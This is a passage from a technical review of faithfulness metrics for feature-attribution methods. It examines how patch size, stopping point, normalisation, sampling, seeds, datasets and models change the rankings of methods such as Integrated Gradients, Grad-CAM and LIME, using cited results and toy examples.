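Larger patches require fewer model runs. A 224×224 image needs 784 runs per method with 8×8 tiles and 256 with 14×14 tiles. Scattered missing pixels also look like noise, and networks can react strongly to small, meaningless changes in the input. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) points out that removing a tile can disrupt a network even if the tile contains no meaningful information. A method could then score well by finding the pixels that confuse the network fastest.

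Large patches remove recognisable pieces of the image, but they discard detail in the heatmap. A heatmap that picks out a cat's whiskers scores no higher for it if the patch containing them also covers half the face. Large patches should therefore favour methods with coarse heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM. But they can also help methods with fine heatmaps, because evaluators often rank patches by the sum of the attributions inside them, which averages out pixel-level noise.

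Schulz and colleagues scored the same methods with 8×8 and 14×14 tiles on the full ImageNet validation set. Their score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so higher is better. Their method, IBA, adds noise inside the network to find which regions the prediction needs. Guided Backpropagation is a modified gradient, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 | ResNet-50, 14×14 | VGG-16, 8×8 | VGG-16, 14×14 |
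|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA (β = 1/k) | **0.573** | 0.573 | **0.581** | **0.583** |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | **0.577** | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| LRP (α = 1, β = 0) | – | – | 0.471 | 0.486 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.258 |

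On ResNet-50, the top-scoring method depends on tile size. IBA leads by 0.008 with the smaller tiles and trails by 0.004 with the larger ones, a gap that Schulz and colleagues describe as comparable performance. They tuned IBA's settings on this kind of score but ran the other methods with the settings their original authors recommended. On VGG-16, an older network, IBA stays ahead with the larger tiles but loses most of its lead, and Guided Backpropagation overtakes LRP.

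These settings change the ranking of attribution methods much less than the replacement value does. Counting every variant tested and the random control, 2 of 91 pairs changed order on ResNet-50 and 3 of 136 on VGG-16. Kendall's coefficient was about 0.95 for both networks, whereas Stassin and colleagues found values below 0.2 for Pixel Flipping when they changed the replacement value.

The larger tiles helped Integrated Gradients more than Grad-CAM, the coarser method. Integrated Gradients gained 0.023 and 0.033, while Grad-CAM gained 0.005 and 0.007. Averaging out the noise probably mattered more than losing detail, at least between these two sizes.

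There is much less evidence here than for replacement values. Picard and colleagues compared eleven replacement schemes, whereas this test compares two fairly similar tile sizes. It also can't separate the effects of patch size and step size, because the evaluator measures after each tile, so both change at once. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) varied the replacement image and the masks that RISE uses to build its heatmaps, but removed one pixel per step in every scoring run, so it didn't test either setting.

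### Where to stop

Studies differ in how much of the image they remove before stopping. Petsiuk and colleagues removed the whole image, whereas *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), which tests a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned examples, stops after the first 2% of the image area.

Changing the stopping point can reverse the ranking of two methods only if their curves cross. Scores taken from a single point on the curve are especially sensitive to this choice. In the four-feature model, A has the higher comprehensiveness for the top feature (6 versus 2), but B has the higher comprehensiveness for the top two (8 versus 7). The area under the curve is more stable because it still includes the early measurements. A has the better Deletion score wherever the evaluator stops, as long as features are removed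 one at a time.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports Pixel Flipping scores, where lower is better, for a vision transformer on 565 ImageNet photographs. The test stops after flipping either 5% or 20% of the pixels. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, ranks first at both cut-offs (7.77 at 5% and 6.43 at 20%), and another LRP variant ranks second (7.93 and 6.64).

Further down, 8 of the 55 pairs change order, and Kendall's coefficient is about 0.7. Several of these pairs are practically tied at 5%. For example, a third LRP variant scores 8.19 (95% confidence interval 8.05 to 8.31) and TIBAV, a method designed for transformers, scores 8.13 (8.01 to 8.24). At 20%, the LRP variant is clearly ahead, with 6.97 (6.78 to 7.15) against 7.60 (7.46 to 7.74). In this comparison, the longer curve mostly separates methods whose scores are too close to distinguish on the shorter one.

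### Normalisation

Dividing one image's attributions by a positive constant changes neither their ranking nor a correlation score. The effect of taking absolute values depends on patch size. Suppose patch A contains attributions of 5 and −4, and patch B contains 1 and 1. The sums are 1 and 2, so the evaluator removes B first. With absolute values, the sums are 9 and 2, so it removes A first. If it removed single pixels instead, it would remove the pixel with 5 first either way.

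This may explain one of the largest differences in Schulz and colleagues' results. On ResNet-50 with 8×8 tiles, the method they call Gradient scored 0.002, about the same as random, and Saliency scored 0.287. Both start from the same gradient, but Saliency in its original form takes absolute values.

Evaluators can also rescale the model's outputs. Schulz and colleagues replace each probability p with

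(p − b) / (t − b)

where t is the average probability for the intact images and b the average for the fully degraded ones. This makes networks easier to compare. It can't reorder methods on a given network, because t and b are the same for all images and methods.

Rescaling each image's score by that image's own range can change which method ranks first, because it gives more weight to images with a small range. Suppose method A scores 0.06 better than method B on an image where the output falls by 0.9 in total, and 0.03 worse on one where it falls by 0.3. A has the better plain average. After dividing by each image's range, A is 0.067 better on the first image and 0.1 worse on the second, so B has the better average.

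Some faithfulness scores for language models use the size of each token's attribution to decide how much of that token to remove. A method that gives higher attributions overall then keeps a different amount of text from one that gives lower attributions, even if both rank the tokens identically, so comparing their scores is unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for this by normalising for the expected loss of information. Leaving out this normalisation can therefore also affect the result.

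### Subset size and number of draws

To compute a correlation score, the evaluator removes many random subsets of features, rather than removing features in order, and measures how well the subsets' summed attributions correlate with the resulting drops in the model's output. The subset size determines how much is removed, as the stopping point does in ordered removal.

When Schulz and colleagues scored attribution methods with Sensitivity-n, the best method depended on how many pixels were removed. They tested subsets from a single pixel up to 80% of the image, drawing 100 subsets of each size for each of 1,000 images. With small subsets made of 8×8 tiles, Occlusion with 8×8 patches performed perfectly because it computes nearly the same thing as the score. Its attributions are the drops in output that the score measures when one tile is removed. Above about 2,000 removed pixels, a version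 of IBA did best on both networks.

They first removed scattered single pixels, but all methods then scored in the lowest tenth of the scale. Switching to tiles spread the scores over about 30% of it. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) also adjusted the parameters of their scores to get what they considered an appropriate distribution. A score that can't distinguish methods is of little use, but a setting that spreads the methods out may still rank them in the wrong order.

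Quantus' *Tutorial*, a notebook for a software library that scores attributions, sets up a more systematic test. It computes Faithfulness Correlation for four attribution methods on 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. The test covers 60 settings, which combine three subset sizes (2, 52 and 102), two numbers of draws (100 and 200), five replacement values and two correlation coefficients. The notebook contains the code but no results. It also lists normalisation and absolute values as options, but leaves both switched on throughout.

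The code has two mistakes that need fixing before reuse. It labels every result "spearman", including those from Pearson's coefficient, so results from both coefficients end up in the same ranking. It also gives rank 1 to the lowest correlation, although a higher correlation is better.

The number of draws matters most for single images. When the true correlation is weak, the standard error of its estimate is roughly 1/√n for n draws, or 0.1 for 100 draws and 0.07 for 200. Averaging over 200 images reduces these errors to about 0.007 and 0.005. A hundred draws may therefore be enough to compare methods whose averages differ by several hundredths, but far too few to choose the best heatmap for one image.

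### Removing the randomness

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of sampling noise in Infidelity, another widely used score. Infidelity adds random noise to the input, uses the attributions to predict how the output will change, and averages the squared error of the prediction, so lower scores are better. Because the score depends on the size of the predicted change, doubling every attribution can make a perfect score worse, so normalisation affects this score too.

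One study computed 640 noisy versions of each skin-lesion image and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The uncertainty ranges of the attribution methods overlapped heavily, so small samples could not reliably tell the methods apart. The true uncertainty is larger than the study measured, because samples drawn from the same 640 versions have many versions in common.

Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), removes features in order of attribution, as Deletion does, but also checks the direction of each change. For one feature, the calculation amounts to

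sign of the attribution × sign of the change in the feature × change in the output

In this form, a positive result means that the attribution correctly predicted the direction of the output change. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (0.4, 0.9) again, and replace x₁ with 1. The output rises from 1.7 to 2.9. Deletion counts this rise against Saliency, which ranked x₁ first. DPC counts it as a success, because Saliency gave x₁ a positive attribution and raising x₁ raised the output. The final score compares removing features from most to least relevant with removing them in the reverse order, and gives more weight to the early steps.

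DPC needs 40 model runs per image, compared with 640 for Infidelity, and gives the same result every time. It was 8.3 times faster by mean running time and 9.9 times faster by median. Iselborn and colleagues tested it on skin images and credit records, with two models for each. They report results for 4,744 explanations, which is the number of attribution method settings, not of explained inputs. LIME alone had up to 1,536 settings per model.

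It is less clear that DPC measures the same thing as Infidelity. Better explanations should have a higher DPC but a lower Infidelity, so perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of −1. Without LIME, the correlations on the four models ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. For LIME's settings they ranged from −0.83 to +0.70, where +0.70 means that settings that did better on one score mostly did worse on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to outliers and the narrow range of the Infidelity scores, and argue that DPC is right where the two scores differ.

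A deterministic score still depends on its settings. DPC uses the dataset mean as the replacement value. Its 20 steps suit the credit records, which have 20 features, but on a 224 by 224 image each step covers about 2,500 pixels. DPC adds up the attributions and changes for those pixels before taking the signs, so positive and negative values can cancel out. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that DPC is less accurate on images, and leave the effect of the number of steps to future work.

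### When the heatmap itself changes

Attribution methods can also use random sampling earlier, when they compute the heatmap. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of attribution methods, but not the scoring, on 1,735 ImageNet images and four networks. Some heatmaps changed dramatically. Rerunning LIME with a different random seed was enough to change its explanation of the same prediction. Brunke and colleagues later found similar instability in RISE. They ran it three times per image with up to 32,768 random masks, four times the usual number, and the heatmaps converged by their criterion for only 389 of 1,000 images.

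In Bansal and colleagues' study, the average Deletion and Insertion scores barely changed with the seed. Much of this stability comes from averaging. If a new seed improves some heatmaps and worsens others independently, the average over 1,735 images varies about 42 times less than the score of a single image. A stable average is therefore no evidence that an individual heatmap would stay similar in a second run.

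Other settings shifted the averages much more than the seed did. LIME divides an image into regions and then removes them, and changing the number of regions made the average Insertion score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest blur that destroys a prediction, changing the number of search steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed. These settings probably shift many heatmaps in the same direction, so averaging over more images would not remove their effect.

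## Do rankings carry over to other datasets and models?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the scoring but kept the network and images fixed. People who use attribution methods often have a different network and different images from those used for the published ranking. For example, the ranking may come from a ResNet and ImageNet photographs, while they have another network and satellite images.

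### Twenty-six cases

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, presents one of the broadest tests of whether rankings carry over to other datasets and models. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods: Saliency, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Deconvolution. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Deconvolution is a modified gradient that passes only positive signals backwards.

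The study tested 13 of the 24 possible pairings of six convolutional networks with four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes), NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images) and Places-365 (scenes). For each pairing, it measured how fast accuracy falls under most-relevant-first (MoRF) and least-relevant-first (LeRF) removal, which makes 26 cases.

The study had results for every combination of three networks and three datasets, and computed Spearman correlations between the rankings from these combinations. It counted a correlation above 0.8 as strong.

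| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order (MoRF or LeRF) | 9 | 0 |

The only two strong correlations across networks were both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101. Some methods' rankings changed a lot. On VGG-19 under MoRF, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on Food-101. LRP was the worst method on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Filling the gaps with ROAD, which was designed to make MoRF and LeRF agree, produced no strong correlation in any of the four cases tested.

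These counts understate the agreement between rankings, because two rankings can miss the threshold and still have a lot in common. With eight methods, the correlation falls to 0.76 if one method moves four places and the four it passes each shift by one. Two random orderings of eight methods would pass the threshold only about once in a hundred tries, so five passes out of 18 is far more than chance would give. A ranking on one dataset therefore gives some information about the ranking on another, but not enough to rely on.

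Some of the disagreement may also come from near-ties between methods. In the MoRF charts for Food-101 and ImageNet, accuracy is below about 30% of its original level from the first measurement onward. This left the methods little room to differ, so a small disturbance could easily reorder them.

Each case also uses only one trained network. Duan and colleagues trained the Food-101 and satellite networks themselves and used ready-made networks for ImageNet and Places-365. Changing the dataset therefore also changed the training run, and sometimes the training recipe, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one affected the rankings.

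Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested 14 methods on eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and similarly found that results on one dataset did not necessarily generalise to the others. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many reference images to approximate Shapley values, did not always beat plain DeepLIFT, although it takes more computation. Their design has the same difficulty, because they used a small network for the digits and ResNets for the larger images.

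### Checkpoints from one training run

Duan and colleagues did find that rankings were fairly stable across stages of training. They saved a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and ranked the methods on each copy. They counted one difference between the final ranking and those at epochs 100 and 150, and two between the final ranking and the one at epoch 50. This held for both MoRF and LeRF.

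Stopping this training run somewhat earlier would hardly have changed the ranking. But this result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for independently trained networks, because the four copies share their starting weights and each continues training from the one before.

The later copies are probably very close to each other, too. Duan and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, along a cosine curve. If that curve spans all 200 epochs, the learning rates after epoch 100 add up to only 18% of the total for the run, and those after epoch 150 to 2.5%. A network trained from another random start could learn different features, but the test didn't include one.

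### What a pooled leaderboard means

To get a single answer from the 26 cases, Duan and colleagues first take each pair of methods and find the share P of cases in which one beats the other. They convert it to log-odds,

log(P / (1 − P))

which is zero for an even split. Then they look for one score per method such that the difference between any two scores equals the log-odds for that pair. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and eight scores can't usually satisfy 28 equations at once, so the result is a compromise.

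The last column below turns each gap back into a number of wins, assuming natural logarithms.

| Method | Score | Wins over the next method implied by the gap, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2.320 | 14.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.074 | 19.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.078 | 19.6 |
| Saliency | −0.048 | 14.1 |
| LRP | −0.223 | 13.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.259 | 17.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.968 | 24.8 |
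| Deconvolution | −3.973 | – |

The leaderboard has no error bars, and it needs them. Two evenly matched methods would split 26 independent cases at least as unevenly as 15 to 11 more than half the time. These cases aren't even independent, since each network appears under both removal orders. First place is therefore a toss-up between Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, and the order of the fourth, fifth and sixth methods means nothing. That Deconvolution comes last is much safer. (How far behind it falls is less certain, because the log-odds are infinite for a pair in which one method wins every case, and the score then depends on how the evaluator gets round that.)

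Even with error bars, the scores would describe only this collection of cases. Ten of the 26 cases use satellite images and four use Places-365, because Duan and colleagues ran more networks on the satellite images. A different mix of cases would give different scores. When the cases disagree, the method that wins most often may still be a bad choice for a particular network. Gradient×Input leads here, but it barely beat a random ordering in the comparison by Blücher and colleagues.

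Duan and colleagues expect a more varied set of cases to cancel out the bias that masked pixels introduce. That works if the bias favours different methods in different cases, but pooling cases won't remove a bias that favours the same method every time.

### Why another model can reverse the ranking

Two toy models from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how a change of model can be enough. Each has four features that are either on (1) or off (0):

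OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

With all features on, both models output 1. Suppose method A removes the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, and method B in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. The table gives the average drop in output over the four removals, so higher is better.

| Model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| OR | **0.600** | 0.425 |
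| AND | 0.850 | **0.925** |

In the OR model, x₁ and x₂ are duplicates, so it helps to remove them together. In the AND model, removing x₁ eliminates the first term, so removing x₂ next has no further effect. Both rows use the same input and replacement value, and each method has the best possible order for one of the models.

Real datasets presumably differ in the same way. An aerial photograph of a forest has trees all over it, so a network can recognise the forest from any part that is left. A picture of an aeroplane on a runway may have all its evidence in a few percent of the pixels. A coarse heatmap therefore scores only slightly worse on the forest, but on the aeroplane it scores much worse because the first pixels removed include tarmac that the network doesn't need.

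The effect of the replacement value also depends on the dataset, because replacing pixels that already resemble it removes little information. For example, a grey patch removes more from a photo of a brightly coloured dish than from a photo of concrete.

A network's confidence can also change the ranking, even when it changes none of the network's decisions. In the four-feature model from the step-size example, method A's removals gave outputs of 10, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and method B's gave 10, 8, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the network subtracts 2.5 from this output, multiplies the result by 0.2, and converts it to a probability with the usual logistic function. Method A then has the better Deletion score, 0.544 against 0.569. If the multiplier is 1 instead, the network is more confident but still switches class at the same point, and method B has the better score, 0.526 against 0.540. With the sharper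 curve, the score depends mostly on the steps around 2.5 and much less on the fall from 10 to 4.

Duan and colleagues did not test these causes separately, so nobody can say from their results which of them moved Guided Backpropagation on VGG-19.

### When only one class responds

Results differ even between classes in the same dataset. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) scored five attribution methods on four time series datasets with two network architectures. Their score is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves over the first 50% of the series, so higher is better and a random order gets about zero.

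On the two-class dataset FordB, with the InceptionTime network, the better attribution methods got good scores for series in class 1. For class 0, the scores clustered around zero, and removing the highest-ranked features had barely more effect than removing the lowest-ranked ones. Baer and colleagues suspect that the network associates the replacement value with one class. If so, inserting that value into a series of that class supports the prediction, however good the attribution is.

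They propose a penalty for this. For two classes with average scores S₀ and S₁, the adjusted score at full penalty is

mean score − ½ |S₁ − S₀|

When the classes have equal numbers, as in their samples, the score after the penalty is the lower of the two class averages, so both averages can be calculated from their results. On a similar dataset, FordA, with a ResNet and zero as the replacement, an occlusion method scored 0.130 before the penalty and 0.005 after it. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.005 and the other about 0.255. If nine in ten test series came from the responsive class, the same heatmaps would score about 0.23 before the penalty, and with the opposite mix about 0.03.

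This also limits what we can conclude from the ranking of methods. With InceptionTime on FordA, Integrated Gradients scored 0.173, GradientSHAP (a related method that uses random reference inputs) 0.149 and SmoothGrad 0.051. After the penalty, all three scores were within 0.001 of zero. The ranking came entirely from one class, and the test could not distinguish these methods on the other class.

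No single replacement value fixed the problem for every dataset and attribution method. Among constants between −2 and 2, 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores on FordA and FordB, but on the Wafer dataset the best constant depended on the attribution method.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found what may be the same effect in text. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models, on classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. They masked tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients until the predicted class changed. The score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens masked by then, and a text whose class never changes contributes zero to the score.

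| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Classification performance (macro F1) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Faithfulness score | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Comments whose class never changed | 9% | 86% |

BERT's score is more than twice RoBERTa's, even though the models are equally good at the task and the attribution method is the same. But among the comments that changed class, the table implies that RoBERTa's changed after about 16% of the tokens and BERT's only after about 67%. The overall scores don't show this because so few of RoBERTa's comments changed class.

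BERT apparently labels most comments toxic once they are mostly mask tokens, while RoBERTa labels them harmless. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two models' scores. RoBERTa's behavior is arguably better, because about 91% of the comments in the dataset are harmless and removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores can be used to compare attribution methods on one model but not the interpretability of different models.

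This behaviour can also come from a model's pretraining and persist after fine-tuning. In a later version of the paper, Crothers reports that classifiers built on FairBERTa, a variant optimised for fairness, consistently get lower faithfulness scores than those built on RoBERTa, although they classify about equally well.

### Putting two models on the same scale

Edin and colleagues try to make scores from different models comparable. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores directly, for instance to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain.

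They use AOPC, the average drop in output, taken over all N removals and leaving out the intact input. For any model and input, some order of removal gives the highest possible AOPC and another gives the lowest. The normalised score is the position between these limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give a perfect order zero. The algorithm printed beside it is correct.)

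In one of their linear models (model 1), the four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1. In another (model 2), they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Suppose the attribution for model 1 is perfect and the attribution for model 2 puts the top two features in the wrong order.

| | Model 1, perfect order | Model 2, top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after each removal | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
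| AOPC | 0.750 | **0.775** |
| Lowest and highest possible | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.35 and 0.90 |
| Normalised AOPC | **1.00** | 0.77 |

The faulty attribution has the higher raw score because model 2 depends mostly on one feature and its output collapses sooner. After normalising, the perfect attribution scores higher. The ranges of possible scores for the OR and AND models don't overlap. The best possible order for the OR model scores 0.6, and the worst for the AND model scores 0.65.

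Language models differ almost as much in the highest AOPC they can reach. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, this maximum was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa but far below it for the BERT.

For texts of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues found the limits by trying every token order. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders, usually five. A 100-token text took about a minute with BERT on a high-end GPU. On one news dataset, the limits didn't settle until the search kept 1,000 partial orders, so the method is slow where features seem to interact most.

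Normalising often changed which model had the higher score. On the longer texts, Kendall's coefficient between the raw and normalised rankings of models ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 when the top-ranked features were removed first. For rankings of attribution methods on the same model, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The small changes among methods arise only from averaging over texts, because normalising gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. The same happens with images when each is rescaled by its own range.

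Their results also show that the method with a large lead kept first place across models, while second place changed when scores were close. They chart four methods on long Yelp reviews for six models, all BERTs and RoBERTas trained on different sets of reviews. DecompX, which traces contributions through all the components of a transformer, came first for every model, nearly always by a wide margin. LIME came second for four models. Integrated Gradients and attention weights each came second for one, by 0.02 or less.

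Normalisation doesn't account for every difference between two models. The search for the highest AOPC uses the same masked texts as the score, so the limit may come from an order that confuses the model quickly rather than one that removes its evidence first. Large differences also remained after normalisation. On long Yelp reviews, DecompX's normalised score was 0.75 for a BERT trained on film reviews and 0.44 for a RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa violates the simplifying assumptions behind attribution methods more strongly, but they haven't tested this.

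### A score with steadier rankings

If confidence and strange-looking inputs cause much of the trouble, a score that avoids both should rank methods more consistently. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) built such a score in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and compute the Spearman correlation between the drops in the logit and the attributions summed within each patch. Only the order of the drops matters, so scaling up a network's logits to make it more confident doesn't change the score. Before scoring, they train each network further on images, half of which are missing one random patch, so that a missing patch is no longer unusual.

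One study scored 23 attribution methods on ImageNet and describes their rankings as fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The rankings also held up when the replacement value changed (correlations of 0.96 and 0.99) and when the number of patches changed (0.90 and 0.93). The scores themselves still depended heavily on the network. They were higher for VGG-16 than for the transformer, and they fell as ResNets got deeper.

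This is the best evidence that rankings can carry over between architectures, but it comes from a single dataset, and the top-ranked method still changed. Grad-CAM and a close relative tended to rank highest on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients with a random reference tended to rank highest on networks with low scores. Deleting one patch at a time also misses any evidence that appears twice. In the OR model, deleting any one input leaves the output at 1, so this score would have no drops to rank. The score may therefore be stable partly because it ignores the interactions in which networks differ.

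## How far do scores move when only the training seed changes?

None of the comparisons between networks so far changed only the training seed. Measuring the seed's effect requires training models with the same recipe and data but different seeds, then scoring each one.

When only the training seed changes, scores can move for two reasons. The new model may rely on different features, in which case a correct attribution should change too. It may also respond differently to masked or blackened inputs, which were not in its training data, and this moves the score even if the attribution is as good as before.

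### Equal accuracy, different features

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one training produces.

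"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" looked for underspecification with stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, it found models with equal test accuracy that behaved differently under stress. If the only problem had been training data that was wrong for the task, identically trained models should all have shown the same defects.

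An example shows how this affects a faithfulness score. Suppose a dataset records the same measurement twice, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The three models below make identical predictions on all real data. The input is (1, 1), removing a feature sets it to zero, and each feature ranking is correct for its own model.

| Model | Correct ranking | Outputs | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | x₁ first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 |
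| f = x₂ | x₂ first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | tie | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.500 |

The correct rankings for the top two models are opposite, and using one model's ranking on the other would give a Deletion score of 0.667. The last model scores worse than the others, even though its attribution is perfect, because it relies on both features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many equally good ones.

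### How much attributions change

Several studies have measured how far attributions differ between seeds. They compare the attributions themselves and don't compute a faithfulness score for each seed.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 models on the same breast cancer data with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. The seed determined which 80% of the rows each tree used. For each model, they ranked the 30 features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed test set. They called any of the 435 feature pairs unstable if more than 10% of comparisons between models put the two features in opposite orders.

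By this definition, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. When each seed also had its own train-test split, the number rose to 162 (37%). Caraker and colleagues attribute the increase to the changing test set, but a new split changes the training data too, so the test set may not account for all of it. The threshold is fairly low. If 3 of the 50 models disagree with the other 47 about a pair, 11.5% of the comparisons between models disagree.

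Rankings were least stable for features that were strongly correlated and about equally important. In the version with changing splits, the worst perimeter and worst area of the cell nuclei (correlation 0.98) swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points (correlation 0.82) swapped in only 2%, because one is clearly more important than the other.

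Caraker and colleagues also prove that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, the same for every seed, and complete (without ties). This is because if one model relies more on the first of two features and an equally good model relies more on the second, a faithful ranking has to order the two features differently for each model.

For small neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Most of this instability came from the models rather than from KernelSHAP's sampling noise. When one fixed network was explained 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs were unstable, falling to 4% with larger samples.

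The pattern is similar in speech. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained speech model wav2vec2 with nine seeds. The models recognised speakers, their gender, or the intent of a spoken command with at least 99% accuracy. For each recording, Shen and colleagues measured what share of the top 20% of attributions two models had in common. With random attributions, that share would be about 20%.

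The typical overlap was mostly below 60%. Integrated Gradients generally agreed best across seeds, while LIME was often barely better than random. Some of LIME's disagreement may come from its own sampling, since Bansal and colleagues found that rerunning it on the same network could change the explanation. Agreement was much higher when Shen and colleagues removed whole words from the commands. An intent often depends on a few specific words, so the models have little room to differ, whereas clues to a speaker's identity run through the whole recording.

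However, high agreement doesn't prove that attributions reflect what the models learned. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of text classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers on top of a pretrained language model. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on 88 to 98% of predictions. Zafar and colleagues then took the 25% of tokens that each classifier's attributions ranked highest, and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either set. With Integrated Gradients, this ratio ranged from 35 to 82%, depending on the dataset and language model.

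They then compared a trained classifier with one whose top layers still had random weights. For plain gradients, the average overlap was 69%, compared with 68% between two trained classifiers. For SHAP, it was 29%, compared with 65%. Much of the agreement between gradient attributions therefore seems to come from the shared language model rather than from learning the task.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing the starting weights made explanations less stable than changing the data order or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). Summaries of many attributions can be stable even when individual maps vary. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), most correlations computed from attribution maps were highly stable across seeds for two image networks.

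### Inputs that training never covered

A seed can also change a score in a way that is unrelated to which features matter. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain this argument in detail in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

Hase and colleagues don't think it is enough to object that the output may fall because a masked input looks strange, at least when evaluating a single trained model. The evaluator replaced some features and the prediction changed, so the replacement caused the change. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model.

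Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to treat features as evidence. That should depend on the data and the training algorithm, not on the seed or the model's built-in tendencies before training. But when a masked input is unlike anything in the training data, the model hasn't learned from the data how to respond, so the seed and those tendencies have more influence. An explanation or score that depends on the response then doesn't reflect what people think it does. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

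Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. The evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a mask token, so every masked input is the same lone mask token. That input never appeared in training, so the training data did not determine the model's output for it.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects comprehensiveness. Suppose the input is the single word "wonderful", and models trained from two seeds both give it a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The word's comprehensiveness is 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. The attribution can't cause this difference, because there is only one feature to rank. For a negative word that both models give a 0.95 probability of being negative, the scores are 0.45 and 0.85. With equal numbers of positive and negative words,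 both models average 0.45, so a stable average could hide large changes in individual scores.

### Five ways to remove a token

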